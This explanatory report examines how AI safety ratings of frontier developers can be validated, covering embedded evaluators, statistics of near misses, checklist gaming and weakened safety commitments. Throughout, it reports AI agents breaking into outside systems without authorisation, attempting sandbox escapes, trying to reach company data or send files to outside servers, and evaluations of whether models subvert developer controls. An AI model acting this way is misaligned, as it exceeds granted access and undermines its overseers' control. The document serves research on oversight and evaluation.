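Embedded evaluators could also choose which transcripts to read and run drills on the systems that staff use every day. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that they try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims, which would give a rater clear results to record.

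Some claims will remain hard to verify even from inside a company. For example, Apollo plans to assess the claim that models at OpenAI have not attempted subversion (secretly working against their developer's controls) during internal use. Suppose models did a million internal tasks, and evaluators read a random 3,000 and found no attempts. The upper bound of 0.1% would still allow 1,000 attempts. Evaluators would also have to search for suspicious cases, and their results would then depend on how good the search was.

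Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluators in September 2026. As late as 5 October, both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions.

Anthropic's first choice, Accenture, also raised doubts about independence, because the two companies already had a joint business group and Anthropic will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against embedding firms that have other significant business with the developer.

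On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received office space, company hardware and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without approval, and Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can say publicly if it thinks the removals are excessive. Other evaluators have weaker terms, and some need Anthropic's permission to publish.

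METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research shows why publication terms matter. The report came from a separate project that began before the September promise, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR saw results for unreleased models and interviewed staff, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish said the details could help other developers go faster. He may be right, but with that evidence redacted, a rater can record METR's conclusion without being able to check it.

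OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and two articles, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months on whether models try to subvert controls and whether their reasoning would reveal it | OpenAI selects the staff they can speak with |
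| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of monitors should follow | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Studies the internal workings of models to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

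OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz considers the investigations valuable but short of what Altman promised.

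The Transluce and Apollo pilots will contribute little to a rating published in 2026. Transluce's six-week pilot starts in early December and ends in January, and Apollo's four-month pilot runs into 2027. But raters can already use the terms of access as evidence. Transluce has promised to list what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm. A rater could count refusals to give access and refusals to confirm, and compare both across developers.

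## Testing whether scores predict near misses

A rater who has scores for each developer and a comparable record of near misses can check whether developers with better scores go on to have fewer near misses. Nine developers are too few for a firm answer, and a quick comparison can easily mislead, as the incidents of 2026 show. The rater can avoid the worst mistakes by settling on the method in advance.

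### A protocol

A rater should settle five things before the test period begins.

1. *Freeze the scores.* The rater leaves a dated copy of the scores and weights with an outsider, and tests that copy even if a company later improves.
2. *State the prediction.* For example, each extra grade point goes with at least 25% fewer near misses per agent-hour. The rater also says which result would count against the rating.
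3. *Fix the events.* The test covers one kind of near miss, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission, and counts each connected chain of actions once. A written rule says whether the event belongs to the model's developer or to whoever was running it.
4. *Fix the window.* Events count by the date they began. The rater then waits for late discoveries, perhaps for a year, since Anthropic took at least six months to find one of its incidents.
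5. *Measure exposure and detection.* Every developer reports agent-hours for the same window and accepts the same planted faults.

The frozen score should not include the outcome it is meant to predict. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute added an indicator for major safety incidents and how companies respond to them. If the institute marks OpenAI down in its next edition for the attack on Hugging Face, its grades will partly be predictions of new incidents from old ones. That may work, but it would be little evidence of whether safety practices matter, so the rater should also test the score without that indicator.

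### Expected counts

The usual model for counts of rare, separate events is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing no events, one event, two and so on when the average is known. For a rating, the average depends on how much risky activity took place, how much of the trouble came to light, and the score:

expected reports = *E* × *d* × e^(*a* + *b* × score)

Here *E* is the exposure in agent-hours and *d* is the share of near misses that the developer detects and reports. The last term is the underlying rate of near misses per agent-hour, where *a* sets the general level and *b* sets how much the rate changes with each point of score. If the rating works, *b* is negative. The rater chooses the values of *a* and *b* that make the reported counts most probable.

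Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is −0.5, so each extra point cuts the rate by 39%.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 3 |
| Near misses per million agent-hours | 4 | 1.5 |
| Agent-hours | 1 million | 3 million |
| Share detected and reported | 50% | 90% |
| Expected reports | 2 | 4 |

Developer B is much safer per hour but can be expected to report twice as many near misses. A researcher who compared the raw counts would wrongly conclude that developers with higher ratings are less safe.

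The Poisson model assumes that one event doesn't make another more likely. AI near misses often break this assumption, because agents reuse what earlier agents left behind and several companies may rely on the same faulty test environment. Counts then vary more than the model allows, so chance differences look statistically significant. A negative binomial model allows for this extra variation but requires an estimate of its size, and nine developers are too few to estimate it well.

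### Simple rivals

A rating, like the nuclear safety survey, has to predict near misses better than last year's incidents do. It also has to predict them better than other simple measures, such as the size of the company and the capability of its best model.

One way to compare them is to ask how probable each forecast made the counts that occurred. Suppose three developers with equal exposure have 0, 2 and 5 near misses. The rating had led the rater to expect 1, 2 and 4, while last year's counts were 2, 1 and 3. Under the Poisson model, the rating's forecasts gave the actual result a probability of 1.6% and last year's counts gave it 0.25%. The rating did about six times better. (A rater who uses last year's counts should replace any zero with a small number, because a forecast of zero makes even one event impossible.)

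With more data, the rater could put the score and the rival predictors into one model and test whether the score still improves the predictions. Nine developers are too few for a model with four predictors, so for now it seems better to publish a separate forecast from each predictor in advance and compare the forecasts afterwards.

### The 2026 grades and the break-ins

The Institute's July 2026 grades appear to provide a test of whether scores predict near misses, because the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the year's break-ins by AI agents became public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta received the four highest scores. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* names the same four companies as having acknowledged that their models accessed real systems without authorisation. Neither Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* nor a later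 version, the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), which runs to 24 October, adds such a case for any of the other five companies.

If break-ins had hit four of the nine developers at random, the chance of hitting exactly the four with the highest scores would have been 1 in 126, or 0.8%. The correlation between a developer's score and whether it had a break-in is +0.89. Anyone who took these results at face value would report a strong, statistically significant finding that safer companies have more break-ins.

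The 1 in 126 figure is much less impressive than it looks because someone calculated it after noticing the pattern. If the four lowest-rated developers had been the ones with break-ins, people would have presented that as proof that the grades work, so the relevant chance is that of a perfect split in either direction, which was 2 in 126. A reader could also have spotted a match with one of the six domain grades, or with the top three. If ten independent patterns would each have seemed striking, and each had a 1 in 126 chance of occurring, the chance of finding at least one was about 8%.

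The match also depends on which events are counted. A test of prediction should leave out events from before 3 June, and Google's three break-ins happened in May. Anthropic's earliest was in January, and the news reports give no date for Meta's. The match also depends on whether blocked attempts count. According to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*, security researchers reported that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 unapproved attempts to reach company data, all of which were blocked. Cohere, a rival developer, said that it had blocked an attempt by one of Alibaba's models to send a file to a server in Beijing.

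In the table, a match counts as at least this close if the ranks of the developers that had an event add up to the observed total or less.

| What the rater counts | Developers with an event | Chance of a match at least this close |
|---|---|---|
| All reported break-ins | The top four | 1 in 126 (0.8%) |
| The same without Google's, which came before 3 June | First, second and fourth | 2 in 84 (2.4%) |
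| Only OpenAI's, if the others also prove too early | Second | 2 in 9 (22%) |
| Blocked attempts as well | The top four, xAI and Alibaba | 4 in 84 (4.8%) |

With a different rating, the match also disappears. In the scores by Stelling and colleagues, the Emirati company G42 comes third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind.

Even the smallest of these probabilities is evidence only against pure chance. Chance was never a likely explanation, because the nine companies differ greatly in size, in what their models can do and in how closely journalists watch them.

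### What could explain the match

The most concrete explanation is a shared testing partner. The security company Irregular ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside systems. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also got onto the public internet during a test by Irregular. Irregular's spokesperson traced Meta's case to the test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. If one fault put all four companies on the list, the match is based on something closer to one independent event than four. The attack on Hugging Face is separate, since it began in OpenAI's own environment.

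The Institute's index gives credit for outside testing before release, but only companies that hire outside testers are exposed to those testers' mistakes. Outside testing, though a good practice, could therefore have raised both the grades and the number of break-ins.

More testing would have the same effect. Anthropic found its first three cases among 141,006 runs. Without the number of runs for DeepSeek or Mistral, nobody can tell whether their models had a lower rate of such cases or were tested less.

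The top developers may also have agents that are better at hacking. In July, AISI gave seven models the same kind of task and monitored them itself, so differences in testing or openness between companies can't explain the results. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took none in 44 runs. That fits the capability explanation, but 44 runs without an unauthorised action are compatible with a rate of up to 7%, so the five models could have the same rate as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was only 3%.

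Differences in disclosure could hide events at the low-rated developers, three of which are Chinese. The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* reports that Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found no evidence that Chinese agents had independently escaped to the wider internet. It also quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who warns that incidents in China might not become public. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* explains that Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

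Openness only partly explains which break-ins become public. Google disclosed its break-ins after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, and Meta confirmed its own after a report in The Information. Journalists may pay more attention to large American companies. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and adds that many of these are not yet public. If every developer eventually turns out to have had at least one break-in, a yes-or-no measure will not distinguish between them, and comparisons will have to use rates.

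Finally, the rating may not have measured the control that failed. In Meta's case, researchers accidentally gave the model live internet access and the name of a real company instead of a fictional target, according to Big Technology's *Here’s Everything OpenAI’s Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking*. None of the Institute's 37 indicators is specifically about whether test networks are sealed, so a company could earn a good grade on all of them and still make that mistake.

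These explanations can all be partly true, but they call for different data.

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| More capable agents | Results for all nine developers' models on the same tasks, with the same access |
| More testing | Agent-hours of hacking tests at each developer |
| More disclosure | The share of planted faults that appears in each developer's log, and outside searches for traces of all nine developers' agents |
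| Events before 3 June | The start date of every event |
| Shared testing partner | Irregular's client list, and break-in rates inside and outside its environments |
| A missing control | A separate score for the isolation of test networks, using only evidence from before 3 June |

Researchers who search from outside often can't tell whose agent they have found. Transluce found attempts to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June, either side of the Institute's cut-off, but could not confidently link them to OpenAI. A group called Swarmchasers recorded 2,818 attempts to get information from Alibaba's map service and linked them to Tencent's cloud. Tencent replied that its agents had been evaluating other companies' models, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. Tencent is not among the nine rated developers, but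 the unnamed models could have come from one of them.

One comparison run by someone other than the developers fits the grades better than the break-ins do. The tracker that Whitehead describes compares how models behave as agents, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, do worst. Alibaba and Mistral, both near the bottom of the Institute's ranking, release such models. This is a reason to suspect that testing and disclosure produced much of the match between the grades and the break-ins, though a model's behaviour in a test is not the same as its developer's safety practices.

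### What nine developers can show

With nine developers, a correlation between scores and near misses has to be stronger than about 0.67, positive or negative, to be significant at the usual 5% level. A score would then have to explain about 44% of the variation in near misses. Correlations in other industries were much weaker. The correlation was about 0.24 for heart attack care, and the significant correlations at 63 nuclear sites ranged from 0.26 to 0.45. Morrow and colleagues also cite pooled studies of safety culture and accidents, mostly outside nuclear power, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.39 in size.

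Power is the chance that a study will detect a relationship that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a correlation *r*, the number of units this takes is roughly

3 + (2.8 / artanh *r*)²

where artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, is a standard function on calculators, and 2.8 combines the 5% significance level with the 80% power. For *r* = 0.35, artanh is 0.365 and the answer is 62.

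| True correlation | Units needed for 80% power | Chance that a study of nine developers detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 134 | 9% |
| 0.35 | 62 | 15% |
| 0.45 | 37 | 22% |
| 0.67 | 15 | 51% |

The nuclear study covered 63 sites and was therefore about the right size to detect a correlation of 0.35. Morrow and colleagues had expected a correlation between 0.20 and 0.30, and their study had only about a 50% chance of detecting one in the middle of that range.

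A study of nine developers is hard to interpret whether or not its result is statistically significant. If the true correlation has a magnitude of 0.35, the few studies that reach significance will all report at least 0.67, nearly double the true value. A nonsignificant result shows very little. For example, an observed correlation of −0.3 is compatible with anything from −0.80, which would mean the rating is excellent, to +0.45, which would mean it ranks companies backwards. The rater should publish that range instead of reporting "no relationship".

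Counting events over several years helps somewhat. Suppose highly rated developers average two near misses a year and poorly rated ones four. To detect the difference with 80% power, the years of observation needed in each group are

2.8² × (2 + 4) / (4 − 2)² = 11.8, or about 12 developer-years.

If the smaller group has four developers, this takes three years. But that estimate depends heavily on the Poisson model's assumptions. If clustering makes the variance of the counts three times their average, the study needs 36 developer-years in each group, or nine years. The formula also assumes that all developers in a group have the same rate of near misses. If one careless company causes most of the near misses among the poorly rated developers, three years of data will mostly reflect that company's behavior and provide little evidence about whether the rating predicts near misses.

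Counting less serious but more frequent events would shorten the test. If developers in one group averaged 20 such events a year and those in the other averaged 40, a little over one developer-year of data from each group would be enough to detect the difference. However, less serious events are usually weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

### Teams, models and deployments as units

If there are too few companies, a rater can score something more numerous, such as teams. Morrow and colleagues describe a precedent, a 2000 study by Dov Zohar that surveyed work groups within one manufacturing company. The groups' views of how seriously the company took safety predicted minor injuries over the next five months. Morrow and colleagues add that it is difficult to generalise from groups to whole organisations.

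AI developers could do something similar with the teams that run agents. Ten teams at each of nine developers would make 90 units, but teams at the same company share managers, security staff and software. If the correlation between teams within a company is 0.3, the 90 teams provide about as much information as 24 independent ones (90 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)). The result would also mainly identify teams that need attention within a company, which is less useful to an insurer trying to identify the companies that need it.

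Models from the same company can behave very differently. Business Today's *AI safety alarms grow* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, while its Mythos model reportedly did so in 25%. A single score for Anthropic could not predict that gap, but a score for each model might, for example one based on how the company trained and tested it. Comparing models is therefore a good way to validate model scores. It adds almost nothing to a test of company ratings, because 30 models from nine developers still have only nine company scores.

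Deployments, each a model in use at a particular customer, are the most numerous units. They can also produce records that the developer doesn't control. The Grok Bot attempts came to light because the customer, the security company NewCore, routes its agents' requests through a gateway that logs them. Events in deployments may also be frequent enough to count. Cohere found the upload behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 of the Alibaba model's actions, but calculated that a service handling 10 million actions a week could see up to 100 attempts. That estimate comes from a competitor, and IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that critics suspected Cohere of steering the model towards the behaviour. Cohere denied steering the original attempt and published its records so that others could check.

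Deployments are an imperfect test because customers' own precautions affect the outcome. NewCore's gateway stopped all 31 requests, but a customer without a gateway might have had a data breach from the same product. Careful customers may also prefer highly rated developers, which would make the rating look better than it is. To account for this, a rater would need many customers who each use several developers' agents with the same settings.

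Reports from the public are easier to get but harder to use. The Loss of Control Observatory, set up with AISI's support, collects users' posts on X about AI systems that deceive people or get around rules. It has recorded more than 1,600 incidents since the start of 2026, according to Profile's *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ*. A developer's total will rise with its number of users and how often they post, so the rater would need to know both before comparing companies.

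### Changes within a company and pooled years

A rater can compare each company with itself over time instead of comparing, say, Anthropic with Mistral. If scores predict near misses, a company's rate of near misses should fall when its score rises. This method controls for anything about the company that stays the same, such as its home country or a long-standing habit of openness.

Testing whether scores predict near misses is hard because frontier developers change in many ways at once. Meta was the only company whose overall grade rose between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Institute's index, and its break-in became public weeks later. The timing proves nothing about the grade, because Meta had released a new model in the meantime and the Institute had added two indicators.

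Companies also tend to improve their practices after a bad year, which can make the changes look more effective than they are. Suppose a developer averages three near misses a year, has six by bad luck, and then reforms. Even if the reforms do nothing, it should expect three the following year. A rater who compares only those two years would credit the higher score with halving the rate. Conversely, when a company starts searching harder for near misses, as Anthropic did in July 2026, its count can rise while its safety improves. A fair comparison needs several years of data on each side of the change and a measure of how well the company detected near misses throughout.

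A hierarchical model combines both kinds of comparison. It estimates a rate for each developer but pulls the estimates towards the industry average, most strongly for developers with the least data. Suppose the industry averages three near misses a year and the model gives that average the weight of two developer-years. A developer with eight near misses in its only year of data gets an estimate of (2 × 3 + 8) / 3, or 4.7, and a developer with none gets 6 / 3, or 2. For an insurer, these estimates are more sensible than the raw rates of 8 and 0.

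The analyst has to choose that weight, normally by estimating from the data how much the members of a group differ from one another. Nine developers give only a rough estimate, so the choice depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. If the average had the weight of ten developer-years, the same two estimates would be 3.5 and 2.7. The analyst should publish results for several weights.

Pooling years also adds less information than the number of observations suggests, because a company's practices are similar from one year to the next. If the correlation between years is 0.7, the 27 observations from three years of data on nine developers provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. If the years are less alike because each brings a new generation of models, data from older years are less useful for predicting the next one.

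### Expert forecasts as a provisional criterion

While near misses accumulate, a rater can compare the scores with expert forecasts of how likely each developer is to have a specified near miss over the next year. If the scores agree with the forecasts, that is some evidence for the rating, and it is available years before a proper validation study.

Agreement between the scores and the forecasts is weak evidence that the scores predict near misses, mainly because the forecasters will probably have read the same company documents and news stories as the raters. The two published ratings agree partly for this reason. Even if the rater hides the scores, the forecasters will still know the companies' reputations. It would help to recruit some forecasters who know things the raters don't, such as security testers who have worked inside several developers, though these testers may have clients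 among the companies they are judging.

If forecasters are asked whether a developer will *report* a break-in during 2027, a good forecaster will give a higher probability to a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds. A rating that matched these forecasts would measure openness. An auditor with the same access to all nine developers should therefore decide whether each event occurred, and the forecasters should know this before they answer.

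Forecasts have an advantage over opinions about a company's safety because they can be proved wrong. Nine yes-or-no questions a year are too few to show which forecasters are good, but splitting each one by quarter and by five kinds of near miss would make 180. Many of the answers would be correlated, since one faulty test environment can settle several at once, so the effective number would be smaller. Even a forecaster who did well on all of them would have shown skill only at predicting near misses. If the forecasters prove accurate, an insurer might reasonably question whether it needs the rating, though the rating could still show a company what to fix, which a probability doesn't.

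## How scores turn into checklist compliance, and how to prevent it

Even a score that predicts near misses may stop predicting them once developers work to raise it. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tended to collapse when monetary authorities used them to control the economy. People now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that is rewarded. In safety ratings, the usual result is checklist compliance, in which a company meets the wording of an indicator without providing the protection it is meant to show.

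In the 1990s, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditing encourages checklist compliance. Auditors can rarely inspect all the work themselves, so they check the organisation's own controls, and the organisation learns to produce records that an auditor can check. These records may then have little to do with the work, or staff may start doing mainly what they can document.

Developers seem to pay attention to ratings. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said the institute's survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. This influence is useful only if companies change their practices as well as their documents.

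### How companies respond to a score

Scoring one task can draw effort away from another. Suppose a security team spends 60 days a year checking that test networks are sealed and 40 days preparing for incidents. If a rater scores only incident response, the team may move 30 days from network checks to incident preparation. Its score would rise, but it would spend half as much time checking the networks. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can't measure an important task, strong rewards for the measurable tasks can do more harm than good.

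Companies may also write documents with the assessor in mind. Stelling and colleagues found that for 16 of their 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. One explanation they offer is that these companies face less pressure to carry out their commitments, so they can more easily publish ambitious ones. G42, for example, scored 90% for its management risk committee, where the median was zero, and 90% for promising yearly external audits. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which helps explain why it covers much of what SaferAI looks for.

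Raters add to the problem when they choose indicators because they are easy to verify. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on practices companies can document may undervalue safety culture. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised roughly yearly reviews by an outside party but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Stelling and colleagues gave that policy 75% for external audit. Under that limit, a reviewer could confirm that a risk report reached the board without checking whether the report was correct.

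Finally, a developer can drop a commitment that it might be fined or embarrassed for breaking. California's fines apply when a large developer violates its own framework, so a company that removes a specific threshold has one fewer way to break the law. The loss in score is small. If all 65 of SaferAI's criteria counted equally, a company that fell from 50% to 10% on one of them would lose only 0.6 percentage points overall. Fear of fines and embarrassment may often push companies towards vague wording more strongly than the rating pushes them towards firm wording.

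### Surgical checklists

Medicine has some of the best evidence on what happens when a useful practice becomes a requirement. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell by almost half after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a 19-item checklist for operations. Before the first cut, for example, the team confirms the patient's identity and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

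Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used such a checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals there in the three months before and after each hospital adopted one.

| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
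| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The odds of death fell by 9%, with an uncertainty range from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. That range rules out anything like the halving in the first study, but the checklist may still have helped. A 20% fall would have meant about 150 fewer deaths among the patients treated after adoption.

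One explanation is that many surgical teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but these were their own figures, and the province published them. Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety research, wrote in an accompanying editorial that the checklist probably failed because staff had not really used it.

The first study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements at the same hospitals could have caused part of the fall in deaths. The hospitals had chosen to take part, and researchers were watching. The share of patients who received all six basic safety measures the researchers tracked rose only from 34% to 57%, which seems a modest change to have halved mortality. At the four hospitals in richer countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that was not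 statistically significant. Ontario's hospitals resembled these four more than the others and had less room to improve.

We can't tell from the Ontario data which explanation is right, because nobody independently recorded whether teams performed each check. If they had, researchers could have compared mortality between operations where the team actually used the checklist and those where it didn't. A rater who accepts an AI developer's own figure for how often staff complete a release checklist will face the same uncertainty. Watching a few randomly chosen release decisions would be better.

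### Paper safety cases and safety audits

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Some AI developers now use them, and the British armed forces have used them for much longer. A Royal Air Force Nimrod had a recently completed safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died.

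The Nimrod Review (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft had missed the dangers that destroyed one of them. BAE Systems, which prepared most of the safety case, presented the work as complete with more than 40% of the hazards still "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". The people involved largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, wrongly approved the work.

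Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who know the system write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that writers would look for dangers instead of arguing for a conclusion they had already reached. An AI rater could follow this by giving credit for hazards that a safety case identified and the company then fixed, and should view a long safety case that found nothing wrong with some suspicion.

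Audits can miss dangers in much the same way. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, examined what 44 major accident reports said audits should have done and identified nine kinds of failure. Some auditors misjudged how serious a threat was, failed to act as a known problem got worse, or concentrated on paperwork at the expense of operations. Hutchinson and colleagues also describe audits "failing silently", when auditors miss a threat while praising the organisation's performance.

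These findings don't show how often audits fail, because an audit that prevents an accident never appears in an accident report. Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight. Another of Hutchinson's studies avoids these problems by looking at what auditors asked companies to correct, whether or not an accident followed. It covered 327 corrective actions and found only a weak connection between audits and improvements in physical safety, according to the podcast The Safety of Work. Hutchinson says audits may make work safer, depending on the circumstances.

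An auditor who looks mainly at documents can also underrate a company that works safely but has few of them. In *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, Bjelle and Sydnes found that the companies they studied managed safety largely through practical experience, while auditors concentrated on formal documents. If those companies wrote more procedures to satisfy the auditors, their audit results would improve even if the work stayed the same.

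Critics of auditing sometimes claim too much, however. The trade magazine Food Safety points out that most of the companies in a list of recent food poisoning outbreaks had acceptable or even exemplary scores from outside auditors, which shows that a good score doesn't guarantee safety. But if, say, 95% of all food companies have good scores, then about 95% of the companies with outbreaks would have them even if the scores were unrelated to safety. To tell whether audits predict outbreaks, we would also need the scores of companies that had none.

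### Commitments that AI developers weakened

xAI's framework is a clear example of a gap between a promise and what the company did. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the promised model card, it had also published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft, and that the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI did publish a model card that month, several weeks after the release.

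The August framework scored 75% for public disclosure of risk assessments, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI. A customer who looked only at that score would not have learned that the model card was late.

Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of the frameworks from xAI and Google DeepMind. The table gives some of the changes in paraphrase.

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
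|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside teams will test its safeguards | Outside teams may receive fuller versions of its publications |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement immediately | It may notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | One threshold is AI research at, for example, twice the pace of 2020–2024 | The threshold is research substantially faster than historical rates |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils review decisions | An "appropriate governance function" reviews them |
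| Google DeepMind | No provision on competitors | A small increase in risk relative to competitors can help justify deployment |

Stelling and colleagues write that neither company clearly justified these changes, though they note that internal practice may have stayed the same or even improved. The Future of Life Institute also credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. A revision can add some protections and remove others, so raters have to compare the versions clause by clause.

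The most prominent retreat has been from promises to pause. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks in general. Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework.

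Some of these changes came before 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic's old policy was also less firm than it looked, since a clause in version 2.2, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

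Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026, arguing mainly that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards.

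This argument has some merit, because a pause by one company may not reduce the risk at all if it only sends customers to a less careful one. But the argument is also convenient for a company that would lose money by pausing, and it becomes dangerous when everyone adopts it. If each developer promises only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, the least careful one determines how safe the whole industry is. A pause would also remove at least one source of risk, which matters most if the pausing company has the most capable model.

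### Telling gaming from honest revision

Companies should revise a safety policy when they learn that it was wrong. A threshold may rely on a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing, or a safeguard may prove useless. A rating that lowered a company's score for every policy change would encourage companies to keep bad rules.

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but timing and explanation provide some evidence. A change looks worse if it comes just before or after a model crosses the old threshold, and better if the company announced it well in advance. A company that revises honestly should also be able to say what it learned and what will now serve the old rule's purpose. If its revisions over several years nearly always reduce its obligations, learning is a less convincing explanation, since new evidence should sometimes justify stricter rules.

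By these standards, xAI's removal of its thresholds looks bad, because a model had just exceeded them and the company gave no clear reason, though it may have had a good one. Anthropic's change looks more like an honest revision, since outsiders can read the reasons and disagree with them. A rater should still lower the score when a company gives up a useful commitment for sincere reasons, because explaining the change does not restore the protection. The rater should record the explanation separately.

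It is hard to decide whether a company that withdraws a promise should score lower than one that never made it. Developers will avoid making promises if withdrawing them lowers their score, but without that penalty they can get credit for a promise and drop it when it becomes inconvenient. A reasonable compromise is to give partial credit at first and full credit only after the company has kept the promise when breaking it would have benefited the company. A rater could also reward companies that agree to announce changes to their promises at least 60 days ahead and to apply the old rules to any model already in testing.

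### Signs of checklist compliance

Four patterns should make a rater suspicious, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise but test results don't | The tests became harder | Repeat an old test on the current safeguards |
| Most developers score near the top | They have all improved | Test a random selection of the practices with full marks |
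| Announced tests go better than unannounced ones | The announced tests were easier | Use the same scenarios and decide at random which to announce |
| The company closes findings, but they recur | The same fault has a new cause | Repeat the original attack after each repair |

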